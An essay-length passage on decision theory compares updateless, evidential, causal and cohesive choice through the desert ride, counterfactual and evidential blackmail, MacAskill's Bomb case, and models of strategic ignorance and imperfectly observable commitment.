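Suppose the agent has a fever and can't tell whether she is in the city or still in the desert. She must decide whether to authorize a payment that will go through only if she is in the city. The fever works like the blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem. An EDT agent authorizes the payment and expects to lose only $10,990, so finding out where she is before deciding would have a value of −$979,010 to her. A CDT agent gains nothing from the fever and would still need to bind herself before talking to the driver.

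An agent who selects a policy pays with or without the fever. Her policy is to pay when she observes that she is in the city, and the driver predicted what she would do after observing this. When she arrives, she learns that she is safe, but she still compares the two policies by the probabilities she had in the desert, so the comparison doesn't change. She also needs to know where she is, because she can't keep her promise without knowing that she has arrived, and if the driver has left her behind, she has to know that she still needs a ride.

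She would still do better than with this policy if she were ignorant of her own future choice and sincerely but wrongly believed that she would pay. The driver detects lies, and she wouldn't be lying. She would get the ride as often as an honest payer and then keep the $1,000, so her expected loss would be $10,000, which is $990 less than with the policy. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that the agents know what they would do in the city. That assumption is reasonable for an agent who understands how she makes decisions, and nobody can decide to be wrong about herself. But self-deception can leave an agent better off than a good policy if other people judge only her sincerity and not what she will actually do.

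### Threats that never arrive

The economist Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, writes that threats are "no good if they cannot be communicated" to their targets. Nobody can intimidate a witness into giving false testimony if she is in custody and cannot receive instructions on what to say. A parent's threat to give a crying child something to cry about fails if the child is crying too loudly to hear it. In his later chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recalls British and American diplomats who tried to warn Iran's leader Mossadegh in the early 1950s and could not tell whether he understood them. If someone can't hear or understand a threat, or can't control himself, the threat can't work, and probably nobody will make it.

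This protection works only if the threatener knows about it. Schelling points out that someone who wrongly believes his threat will reach its target may make it, fail, and then have to carry it out, harming both sides. Secretly leaving one's mail unopened therefore doesn't protect against blackmail.

Being out of reach also has a drawback, as Schelling's example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure* shows. Angelo intends to execute a prisoner and has no reason to torture him until the prisoner's sister comes to plead for her brother's life and turns down a dishonorable bargain that Angelo proposes. Angelo then threatens to torture her brother unless she gives in. Schelling says that she would have avoided the threat if she had never made herself known. But then she could not have pleaded for her brother. If Angelo had been sure that she would refuse whatever he threatened, he would have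 had nothing to gain from the threat, and she could still have made her plea. Schelling lists both refusal and unavailability as protections against extortion.

### Refusing after the demand has arrived

In Soares and Fallenstein's *counterfactual blackmail* problem, refusing to pay protects an agent as well as being out of reach would. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher can predict its behavior perfectly from its source code. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing him and the agent at least $150 million each. If he releases the virus, it will stay inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million before the day ends. He is very risk-averse, so he will release it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

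After the virus is out, a CDT or EDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If he foresees that the agent would refuse, he leaves it alone and it loses nothing. An agent that selects a policy therefore refuses, and would do so even if it found that he had released the virus. Soares and Fallenstein say that in a sense it acts as if it can't tell whether it is really observing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. (Selecting a policy by its causal effects is enough here, though not in *retro blackmail*, where the researcher makes his forecast from a copy of the agent's original code.)

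If the researcher knew that the agent never read its messages, he would leave it alone too. So reading them costs a CDT or EDT agent $100 million in this problem, while an agent that refuses blackmail loses nothing by reading them.

This blackmailer is unusually easy to deter. He gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it doesn't, so even if he were indifferent to risk, he would have to be more than 60 per cent confident of payment for the threat to be worth making. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well. Two of them are that the threatener can gain a lot compared with what he can lose, and that carrying out the threat would hurt the target much more than the threatener. Neither holds here. Deterring a blackmailer who risked almost nothing would take a much more convincing policy of refusal.

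### A message that is worth reading

In *evidential blackmail*, also from Soares and Fallenstein, the agent can gain from reading the blackmailer's message. The agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is rumored to be involved in a scandal. It thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay on receiving the message, or there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. He explains this rule in the message without revealing which case applies.

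An EDT agent pays. Given that it has received the message, paying would mean there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, while refusing would mean there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying only affects in which cases the message arrives, not whether there is a scandal.

| Agent | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and would pay | message arrives, pays $100 million | no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
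| Reads and would refuse | no message, loses nothing | message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |
| Never reads messages | loses nothing | loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An EDT agent would pay up to $99.6 million to avoid receiving the message. One standard defense of EDT is that an agent who knows herself well enough learns nothing important from her own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why this defense fails in *XOR blackmail*, their version of the problem, where the bad news is a termite infestation. An EDT agent pays even if she already knows that she will. The researcher's rule for sending the message links paying to good news, and the agent cannot remove that link by examining her motives.

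EDT would give better advice if the agent chose a policy before any message arrived. A policy of paying would then be evidence of an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing. A CDT agent refuses even after reading the message, because paying can't affect whether there is a scandal.

The table gives the same expected loss for the agent that refuses and the agent that never reads its messages, because it counts only the ransom and the damage. But the agent that refuses also gets a perfect forecast, because the researcher sends it a message only if there is a scandal. When a message arrives, the agent's probability of a scandal rises from 0.4 per cent to certainty, and it might sell its shares before the news breaks. If selling saved it $50 million, its expected loss would fall from $0.6 million to $0.4 million, so reading its messages would be worth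 $200,000. In the termite version, the owner could call an exterminator. A researcher who wanted only money might not write to an agent that would refuse. The agent would then lose the forecast, but it would be no worse off than if it never read messages.

### Blackmailers who threaten regardless

Some blackmailers don't care what their target will do, or are bad at predicting it. Suppose that in counterfactual blackmail a fraction *q* of possible blackmailers release the virus whatever the agent would do, and the rest release it only if the agent would pay. An agent that pays loses $100 million in every case. An agent that refuses loses $150 million with probability *q*. Refusing is the better policy if 150*q* < 100, or *q* < 2/3.

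Refusing saves $100 million if the blackmailer would have left a refuser alone, and costs an extra $50 million if he would have struck anyway. A smaller demand can make refusal much harder to justify. In a similar problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. If this blackmailer has a 0.09 per cent chance of mistaking a refuser for someone who will pay, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. If the chance is above 0.1 per cent, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, so the agent pays.

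Whether updateless decision theory recommends refusing blackmail therefore depends on the agent's prior, the size of the demand and the damage. If one updateless agent thinks *q* is 0.5 and another thinks it is 0.8, the first refuses and the second pays, even though they reason in the same way and receive the same demand.

The agent that refuses may have to accept a large loss. At *q* = 0.5, refusing costs it $75 million on average, while paying would cost it $100 million. If a demand arrives, the agent can infer that this blackmailer threatens regardless, because the others would have left it alone. Paying now would save it $50 million, but it still refuses, because it judges the two policies by the probability it held before the demand came.

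If *q* is above two thirds, an agent that reads its messages does better than one that doesn't. At *q* = 0.9, an agent that never sees the demand can't pay in time and expects to lose $135 million, while the reader pays and loses $100 million. Below two thirds, reading can still help if the agent can tell which blackmailers would have struck anyway and pays only those. At *q* = 0.5, this reduces its expected loss from $75 million to $50 million. But this policy encourages other blackmailers to pose as people who would strike anyway, or to become such people. A blackmailer who does either because he expects to be paid is responding to the agent's policy.

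These figures assume that the indiscriminate blackmailers would also strike an agent that never reads its messages. Some of them might instead spare anyone they can't reach and strike everyone else, because they don't believe that anyone will refuse. If all of them were like this, an agent known never to read its messages would lose nothing, while an agent that read them and refused would still lose $150 million with probability *q*. Ignorance does better here because it is often easier to check that someone can't receive a message than to check that they would refuse. The calculation also leaves out any kind of blackmailer the agent has never thought of.

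### Threats, offers and warnings

The agent in the desert and the stock-market agent facing counterfactual blackmail both hear that they will lose much more if they don't pay. Paying is the better policy in the desert because the driver leaves behind anyone she expects not to pay, while refusing is better under blackmail because the researcher leaves an agent alone if he expects it to refuse. Someone who protected herself from blackmail by refusing to hear any proposals would also miss the driver's offer and lose $1,000,000.

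Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, describes coercion as the art of influencing someone's choice through threats. He observes that carrying out a threat is usually against the threatener's interests, so he has to make it plausible. Schelling says that Angelo values only the threat of torture, not the torture itself. This suggests one way to distinguish offers, threats and warnings. Someone making an *offer* proposes an exchange that would leave the other person better off than if he had stayed away. Someone making a *threat* says he will harm her unless she complies, although he would have no reason to do so if he could not influence her. Someone giving a *warning* tells her about harm that will follow from her action whether or not he can influence her. A man who says he will have a car towed because it is blocking his drive and he has to get to work is giving a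 warning. If he doesn't need the drive and would call the tow truck only to show that he meant what he said, he is making a threat.

In the calculation for blackmailers, a warning corresponds to *q* = 1, so the agent should comply whenever complying is less bad than the harm. An updateless agent needs to know what the other person would do if he expected it to refuse, but it doesn't need to decide which of these words applies. A simpler agent might follow the rule "refuse threats and accept offers", but it would have to tell threats from offers, and people disagree about how to do that.

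They disagree partly because they compare the proposal with different alternatives. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because both sides are better off if the target pays than if the threat is carried out. Once the virus is out, the researcher is in effect selling a valuable service. His demand looks like a threat only if we compare it with a world in which he never released the virus.

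People can also dispute whether the driver is making an offer or a threat. It is an offer if she has every right to drive on, but if she has a duty to rescue anyone she finds dying in the desert, she is threatening to withhold something she owes. The agent's best policy depends on what the driver would do, not on her duties. If she would rescue even someone she expected not to pay, the agent would do better not to pay.

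Ordinary bargaining can contain threats too. Schelling imagines a culture in which nobody can go back on a price after saying "cross my heart". Suppose that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, its owner would sell for $16,000, and he swears to take no less than $19,900. He is offering her a gain of $100 over no sale, but relative to the price she might otherwise have got, he is threatening to block a sale that he wants himself. If he had known that she would refuse any price above $18,000, he would have had no reason to swear to $19,900. Schelling notes that a bargainer known to be unable to receive messages may have an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter her from making her own. A buyer who could receive messages might get the same advantage by ignoring the owner's oath as a matter of policy, but if both sides do this, they may lose the sale.

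A threatener can also make his threat more like a warning by binding himself to carry it out. *The Art of Commitment* recalls a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies anarchists with explosives. He walks freely past the London police because he carries nitroglycerin and keeps his hand on the detonator, and they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. The police can't tell from this whether he carries the explosive only because he expects them to keep away. If he does, he would have had no reason to carry it under a known policy of arresting him anyway. If he would have carried it regardless, that policy gets people killed.

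## Whether it is rational to follow the policy after learning

A passenger who pays the driver after reaching the city, and an agent that refuses a blackmailer who has already released his virus, both know that they would now be better off abandoning the policy. The argument against staying ignorant assumes that they will follow it anyway.

### A box with a bomb in it

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) uses a case called Bomb to argue that no rational agent would keep to such a policy. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left holds a bomb that will certainly burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to see which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if the simulation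 took Left. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right. Nobody will ever predict the agent's behavior again, so she has no reputation to protect.

Under CDT and EDT she takes Right and pays the $100, while under FDT she takes Left and burns. Suppose that burning is as bad for her as losing $10 million. A policy of taking Left even when she sees a bomb then has an expected loss of $10 million × 10⁻²⁴, far less than a trillionth of a cent. A policy of taking Right costs her $100 almost every time. Judged by the prior probabilities, Left is the better policy unless she counts burning as worse than losing 100 trillion trillion dollars.

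MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this constraint, an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each action would yield, should take the action that yields the most. Leaving $1,000 in a transparent box also violates it, but the violation is much harder to accept in Bomb.

Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied to MacAskill that taking Left is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers do across that whole process. MacAskill objects that the prior is a poor standard. If someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus, he says she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers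 that the policy of eating whichever she turns out to like beats "always avocado" even by the prior. This answers the sandwich example but doesn't help much with Bomb, where following the best policy by the prior means taking Left and burning.

The case also leaves open what the simulated agent saw. Wei Dai pointed out in the same discussion that if the simulation saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it. The bomb must then be the predictor's mistake, and UDT also recommends Right. Bomb is a problem for UDT only if the predictor showed the simulation a bomb, and in that case the agent who sees a bomb may be the simulation.

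Neal (2026) makes a similar point about the original Newcomb problem in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He defends taking both boxes against any predictor that could be built today, but argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. If a simulated person is conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, she can't tell whether she is simulated, and even under CDT she should take one box, because her choice may cause the predictor to fill it. The same doubt in Bomb would leave the agent uncertain of her situation, so Guaranteed Payoffs would not strictly apply.

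Dai nevertheless thinks that a version of the argument works for human beings. Someone who cares only about herself, not her copies, can reason that if she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her because the simulation ends when she makes it, and that if she is real, Left kills her. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before looking. Dai agreed, but said she could still answer that she hadn't done so.

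### Wanting to be bound and not wanting to comply

Some causal decision theorists give that answer in general. In *The Newcomb Problem*, Burgess (2004) divides Newcomb's problem into two stages. Before the predictor has gathered his information, the agent can still influence the prediction, so she should commit herself to taking one box. After that, it is rational to take both. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) compares this to the toxin puzzle, in which someone earns a fortune if she intends tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not she then drinks it. She has a reason to form the intention but no reason to drink. Yudkowsky and Soares report that James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, accepted in a 2015 conversation that this kind of inconsistency over time can be rational.

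The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why committing to a plan can be rational even when complying with it is not. Committing oneself here means turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. On this account, Ulysses' staying at the mast doesn't show what an untied man should do.

An agent who expects to be tempted to abandon her plan can respond in four ways. A modified version of the desert problem shows how they differ. The driver now predicts what the passenger will do, with 99 per cent accuracy, instead of judging her sincerity. The passenger, an EDT agent, can also buy a drug that brings on the fever, so that she decides whether to pay without knowing if she has reached the city.

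A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes she will follow it, but she chooses again at every step. In the desert she plans to pay, and she sees no use for the drug because she expects to pay without it. Once in the city, however, she would keep the money. The driver foresees this and usually leaves her behind.

A *sophisticated* chooser works out what she would do later and picks the best plan that she would actually carry out. She knows that she wouldn't pay if she could see that she was safe, so she buys the drug, or a contract that takes the money from her account, if either is for sale. She is consistent in the sense that she never makes a plan and then breaks it.

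Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended *resolute* choice, in which a person treats having adopted a plan as a reason to carry it out. A resolute chooser who decides in the desert to pay will pay when the time comes.

The fourth position comes from Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Under his *cohesive decision theory*, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. She ranks each complete strategy CS, which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, by

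CoEU(CS) = Σ_i ic(w_i : CS) · iu(w_i),

where the w_i are the ways the world might be, ic gives her initial probabilities for them on the supposition that she follows CS, and iu gives her initial utilities. Then she takes the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation.

| Passenger | What she does in the city | Expected loss | Most she would pay for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | keeps the money | $990,000 | nothing |
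| Sophisticated, no drug or contract | keeps the money | $990,000 | $979,010 |
| Sophisticated, with drug or contract | pays | $10,990 plus its price | already protected |
| Resolute | pays, because she planned to | $10,990 | nothing |
| Cohesive | pays | $10,990 | nothing |

Resolute and cohesive choosers act differently if the passenger was unconscious in the desert and first hears of the arrangement when she wakes up in the city. A resolute chooser made no plan, so she has no reason to pay, and a driver who foresaw this would probably have left her in the desert. A cohesive chooser pays anyway, because Meacham's theory requires no earlier plan, foresight or willpower. This makes it the closest of the four theories to UDT, though it can use either causal or evidential probabilities and does not refer to algorithms.

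Updateless choice requires a suitable set of initial probabilities. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first probabilities the agent ever had, and prefers those she ought to have if she had no evidence. Her choices are then judged by probabilities very different from any she has ever held.

### The case for complying, and where it assumes its conclusion

Yudkowsky and Soares note that even CDT and EDT agents would precommit if they had advance notice of the transparent boxes. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Burgess would reject this step, because binding oneself before the forecast changes the forecast, while an unbound agent who leaves the money behind afterwards causes only a loss of $1,000. Anyone who claims that either both are rational or neither is denies the distinction between intending and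 doing on which Burgess relies.

They put more weight on the utility that FDT agents obtain. MacAskill replies that they never settle how to measure it. At different points they refer to what agents with a theory tend to get, to averages over repeated trials, and to how agents would do in worlds other than their own. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the same complaint about the whole field and proposes comparing theories by imagining each one imposed on an entire population.

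In Bomb, which policy does better depends on whom we count. Suppose a trillion trillion people would take Left on seeing a bomb, and as many would take Right. About one person in the first group burns to death and the others lose nothing, while nearly everyone in the second group loses $100. The first group does better on average. But if we count only people who see a bomb, everyone in the first group burns to death and everyone in the second pays $100. Both counts are correct, but someone who thinks the first count is the one that matters has already decided to judge acts by the prior.

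The demand that a theory recommend itself goes back to a question Skyrms raised in 1982. In Meacham's version, a rule recommends itself, relative to a given set of probabilities and utilities, if it ranks the strategy its followers carry out among the best. He doesn't apply this test when the agent expects to forget things, to change what she wants or to break the rule. Even with these exceptions, EDT fails the test in the case of the transparent boxes, because it ranks always taking one box above the strategy its followers carry out.

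CDT fails in a case that involves no information. Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many slices, each half the size of the last. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but if she takes infinitely many slices, she loses 10 by being expelled from Eden. Taking any given slice makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so under CDT she takes them all and ends up at −9. CDT itself ranks stopping after the first hundred slices far higher than taking them all.

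MacAskill also replies that which act is right is a separate question from which character or decision procedure is best to have, and the answers may differ. A utilitarian, for example, may believe that people do more good if they keep their promises without calculating. Similarly, under *global* causal decision theory, which applies CDT to characters and rules as well as acts, it can be best to be the sort of passenger who pays, although paying is the wrong act. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory endorses, but this is a choice about how to use the word.

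Whether a decision theory recommends itself also depends on which probabilities the agent uses to judge it. A rule that takes Left does better than one that takes Right by the probabilities she had before she looked, but much worse by those she has once she sees the bomb. An updateless theory still recommends itself at that point only because it still uses the earlier probabilities.

The updateful side has no neutral argument either. Guaranteed Payoffs requires the agent to hold the contents of the boxes fixed while she compares her options, but an updateless theorist denies that she should. Meacham answers the question "Why should her initial probabilities count?" by saying that we have reason to accept his theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. By that test, the desert case counts in its favor, but Bomb counts heavily against it.

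These arguments show that an agent who complies is usually better off. The case against ignorance needs little more than that, since the driver responds to what the passenger will do, not to whether doing it is rational. But a reflective agent with nothing to hold her to her policy will follow it only as long as she thinks she should. If seeing the bomb would lead her to adopt MacAskill's view, the simulation would have adopted it too, and she will pay $100.

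### Binding from outside

A sophisticated chooser doesn't have to settle this dispute if something outside her can hold her to the plan. Meacham discusses a betting case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius that illustrates this. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

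If an EDT agent hears that she will win, she bets on the Red Sox, because $2 is better than $1. If she hears that she will lose, she also bets on the Red Sox, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. So she always backs the Red Sox, and expects to lose $7 over the series. Without the messages, she would always back the Yankees and expect to win $7. Hearing them therefore has a value of −$14 to her. If she can bind herself to the Yankees beforehand, she can listen to every message at no cost. (A CDT agent backs the Yankees in any case, because the message doesn't change which team her bet would cause her to profit from.)

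Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that results like this should not count against a decision theory, because the trouble comes from the agent's inability to bind herself. Meacham replies that this only shows she would be fine in a different situation. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody excuses a theory's bad advice for that reason. Meacham's own theory lets an agent who cannot bind herself bet on the Yankees.

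Both sides of that disagreement accept that an agent who can reliably bind herself can safely learn. The case for knowledge therefore depends on the agent either being updateless or having good commitment devices. An updateful passenger with an enforceable contract can know exactly where she is, so she will prefer the contract to the drug if they cost the same.

Binding an agent from outside, for example with a contract, takes foresight and money, which choosing updatelessly would not. It can also come too late for a CDT agent. Meacham imagines a Newcomb predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. The CDT agent cannot influence that prediction, however firmly she can bind herself, so she takes both boxes and usually gets only $1,000. A contract also cannot cover a situation that nobody thought to include in it. Updatelessness avoids these problems only if the agent actually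 chooses that way when the time comes, whereas a contract works even on people who would rather break it.

Binding doesn't eliminate the terrible outcome in Bomb. A sophisticated chooser who heard of the problem before the simulation would pay almost $100 for a machine that forced her to take the Left box, provided that the simulation included the machine. In one case in a trillion trillion, she would burn to death while struggling to stop the machine. She would accept the same risk as the updateless agent, for the same saving. The sophisticated chooser and the updateless agent disagree only about whether an agent without a machine should choose Left.

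### Ignorance in place of a missing commitment

An agent who is not updateless and cannot bind herself may have good reason to avoid knowledge, even when no other person is involved. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies someone who repeatedly chooses whether to consume a good that may damage her future welfare. She doesn't know how harmful it is, but she could find out for free. Her preferences are inconsistent over time, so when she chooses whether to consume, she gives later harm less weight than she earlier wanted to give it.

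Suppose an evening's drinking gives a woman 4 units of pleasure but later harms her health by 2 units with probability 0.2, 6 with probability 0.4, or 14 with probability 0.4. In the morning she gives the pleasure and the harm equal weight, so she wants to drink only if the harm is 2. In the evening she gives the harm half as much weight, so she will drink if she expects it to be below 8. If she doesn't know the harm, she expects 8.4 and stays sober, but if she finds out, she drinks when it is 2 and also when it is 6.

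By her morning preferences, learning the harm gains her 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and loses her 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the information is worth −0.4. The loss arises because the fear that the harm might be 14 was keeping her sober, and when she learns that it is only 6, she drinks. If she could commit herself in the morning to drinking only when the harm is 2, the same information would be worth +0.4. Staying ignorant substitutes for the commitment she can't make, but it also means she misses the evenings when drinking would have been worthwhile.

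In this small example the evening self would rather know. But in the richer model, an agent who can't commit her later selves may stop learning at some point even though learning is free. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium in which she stops leaves all her successive selves better off than the one in which she learns everything.

Unlike the drinker, whose ignorance keeps her sober, some people use ignorance as an excuse to indulge. In the experiment in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58 per cent of subjects chose to ignore free information about the calories in a meal, and this led those at risk to eat significantly more.

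Updatelessness about probabilities would not be enough to help the drinker, because how much she cares about later harm changes between morning and evening. Meacham offers two versions of his theory. The version in the formula above uses her initial utilities, so if those are the morning's, she can learn that the harm is 6 and still stay sober. The other version uses her initial probabilities but her current utilities, so she drinks in the evening, and in the morning she still has a reason not to learn how large the harm is.

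## Harms of knowledge that a policy does not remove

An agent who always follows her policy can still lose by learning something. The argument against staying ignorant assumes that other people respond to her policy rather than just to the fact that she knows. They can respond to her policy only if they can tell what it is, and her ignorance is sometimes easier to check than her policy.

*Cooperative Ignorance* (2015), a Ribbonfarm blog essay, passes on some examples that the philosopher J. David Velleman took mostly from Schelling. An ambassador who can't contact his head of state for new instructions negotiates from a position of strength, as does a union leader who can't persuade his members to accept a pay cut. The other side may be able to confirm that the ambassador's telephone line is down. If the line worked, a policy of never asking for new instructions could in principle give him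 the same advantage, but the other side couldn't tell him apart from an ambassador who would call home as soon as the talks went badly.

### How well others must read a policy

In the desert, the driver hardly needs to be able to read the passenger at all. If she is right with probability p about whether the passenger will pay, a passenger who would pay has a smaller expected loss than one who wouldn't when

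1,000p + 1,000,000(1 − p) < 1,000,000p,

which means that p must be above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.025 per cent. For a ride worth S and a fare of c, the threshold is S/(2S − c), so it rises with the fare. At a fare of $500,000 the driver would have to be right two times in three, and at $900,000 about 91 per cent of the time.

The threshold is low partly because the passenger's only alternative is a policy of not paying, which the driver can detect just as accurately. An agent who can prove she is ignorant has a better alternative. Suppose a shopkeeper wants someone to run his shop while he travels, and the job is worth $10,000 to an applicant. If he tells her the combination of the safe, she can also do the banking, which earns her another $2,000. But she could then empty the safe on the last day for a further $3,000, and nobody could prove she did it. If he expects her to steal,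 he stays at home and she gets nothing. He knows for certain whether he has told her the combination, and she has no other way to learn it. But he can judge her honesty only from an interview, and he is right with probability p whether or not she is honest.

| Applicant | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| doesn't learn the combination | $10,000 |
| learns it and would not steal | $12,000 × p |
| learns it and would steal | $15,000 × (1 − p) |

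Ignorance is better than informed honesty if p is below 10/12, or about 83.3 per cent. Planning to steal is worth at most $7,500 if the shopkeeper's judgement is at least as accurate as a coin toss, so it is never better than ignorance. The threshold is higher when honest use of the knowledge is worth less. If the banking earned her only $100, the shopkeeper would have to be right more than 99 per cent of the time before she should want to know the combination.

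Being updateless doesn't help the applicant here. At p = 0.8, her best policy is to decline to hear the combination, which is worth $10,000, compared with $9,600 for informed honesty. She would pay up to $2,000 for a way to make her honesty as easy to check as her ignorance, such as leaving a deposit with a third party to cover the contents of the safe.

Ignorance can be hard to prove too. People can prove they know a combination by opening the safe, but they have no similar way to prove they don't know it. If the combination were on a note somewhere in the shop, the shopkeeper couldn't be sure she hadn't read it. Suppose he believes a true claim of ignorance with probability r. Staying ignorant is then worth $10,000 × r, and informed honesty is better once p is above 5r/6.

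### Commitments that others see imperfectly

These figures depend on the shopkeeper acting on his impression of the applicant. If he also reasons about what she has probably decided, he may ignore that impression, and then her commitment to honesty may be worthless. Economists usually assume both that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these assumptions and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first player's advantage.

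The shop example shows how this can happen. Suppose the applicant knows the combination and decides before the interview whether to steal. The shopkeeper's impression of her is right 99 per cent of the time, but he is already certain that she has decided to be honest. If she seems dishonest, he attributes this to the 1 per cent of misleading impressions and travels anyway. Since he will travel either way, she steals, because she gets $15,000 by stealing and only $12,000 by being honest.

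Honesty therefore can't be part of a *pure* equilibrium, in which neither player randomizes. In the only pure equilibrium, she would steal, and he stays at home however honest she seems. She gets nothing, so she would have done better not to hear the combination. This is true even if his impression is right 99.9999 per cent of the time. An applicant who stays ignorant avoids this problem because the shopkeeper knows what he has told her without interviewing her.

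Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure equilibria. If the players can randomize and the noise is small, his game always has an equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. The shop has such an equilibrium too, if the shopkeeper gains as much by leaving an honest manager in charge as he loses by leaving a thief. In it, the applicant is honest with probability 0.99, and the shopkeeper travels whenever she seems honest and about 80 per cent of the time when she doesn't. She expects about $11,976 whether she steals or not, so she has no reason to change her strategy. In equilibria of this kind, knowing the combination is better than ignorance once p is above two thirds. This threshold is lower than 83.3 per cent because the shopkeeper sometimes travels despite a bad impression.

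Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, had reached a similar conclusion for games with any number of players. Unless the payoffs contain special coincidences, the game without noise has at least one equilibrium outcome in which nobody relies on empty threats and which is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had people play a game similar to Bagwell's example with signals of varying quality. They found no support for his prediction among experienced players, but some support for the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens emphasized.

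A small cost of observing can have the same effect as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the second player has to pay even a little to observe the first player's move, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were invisible. A shopkeeper who is sure that the applicant is honest won't pay for an interview, and an applicant who expects no interview will steal. The value of commitment returns if the players are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, proves that it can also survive in full, in an equilibrium of some contests where the second player chooses how precisely to observe.

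Bagwell's problem also becomes less severe if the shopkeeper isn't sure what kind of person he is dealing with. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* examines such uncertainty about the first player. Suppose that more than 1 per cent of applicants would steal whatever the circumstances, and the rest choose to be honest. A bad impression is then more likely to come from a thief than from an honest applicant, so the shopkeeper stays at home after a bad impression. An applicant who is free to choose now expects $11,880 from honesty and $150 from theft. Because the shopkeeper has a reason to trust what he sees, honesty is again part of a pure equilibrium.

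An applicant who uses FDT might also reject the step in Bagwell's argument that holds the shopkeeper's expectation fixed while she considers switching to theft. If he formed that expectation by working out how she in particular reasons, she would think that he would have expected theft if she had chosen it, so she would stay honest. But if he formed it from his experience with other applicants, it doesn't depend on her choice, and Bagwell's argument applies to her too.

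Slight noise therefore probably doesn't ruin most commitments. But unlike an applicant who visibly doesn't know the combination, one who knows it still depends on what the shopkeeper expects of people like her and on how closely he attends to her.

### People who act against knowledge itself

Some people would act against an agent for knowing something even if they could read her policy perfectly. Yudkowsky allows for this in an online exchange with Martín Soto, a critic of updateless reasoning who had portrayed updateless agents as scared of information. Yudkowsky says a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless a "perverse" agent specifically punishes her for having learned the information. He adds that this punisher must lose by punishing her, because its behavior wouldn't be perverse if it gained.

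This condition only defines when a punisher is perverse. A punisher can still gain by punishing knowledge, as ordinary criminals sometimes do. Suppose a passer-by sees a smuggler's face. Her testimony would send him to prison for ten years, while silencing her would add six months to the time he expects to serve. If he thinks the chance that she will talk is above 5 per cent, he expects to gain by silencing her, so he isn't being perverse.

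His fear is still about what she might do, so a policy of never testifying would protect her if he could see it. But he would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that she would keep to it, and any frightened witness will promise to keep quiet. If he had seen her walk past with her back to him, he would have had no reason to worry.

Even a visible policy won't protect her if her knowledge can harm him without any choice on her part. The police might find a photograph of him on her phone, or notice her expression when they show her his picture. He then has a reason to silence her even if he knows she would never choose to talk. Her policy controls only what she chooses to do, so she would still have a reason to stay ignorant even if he could predict her choices better.

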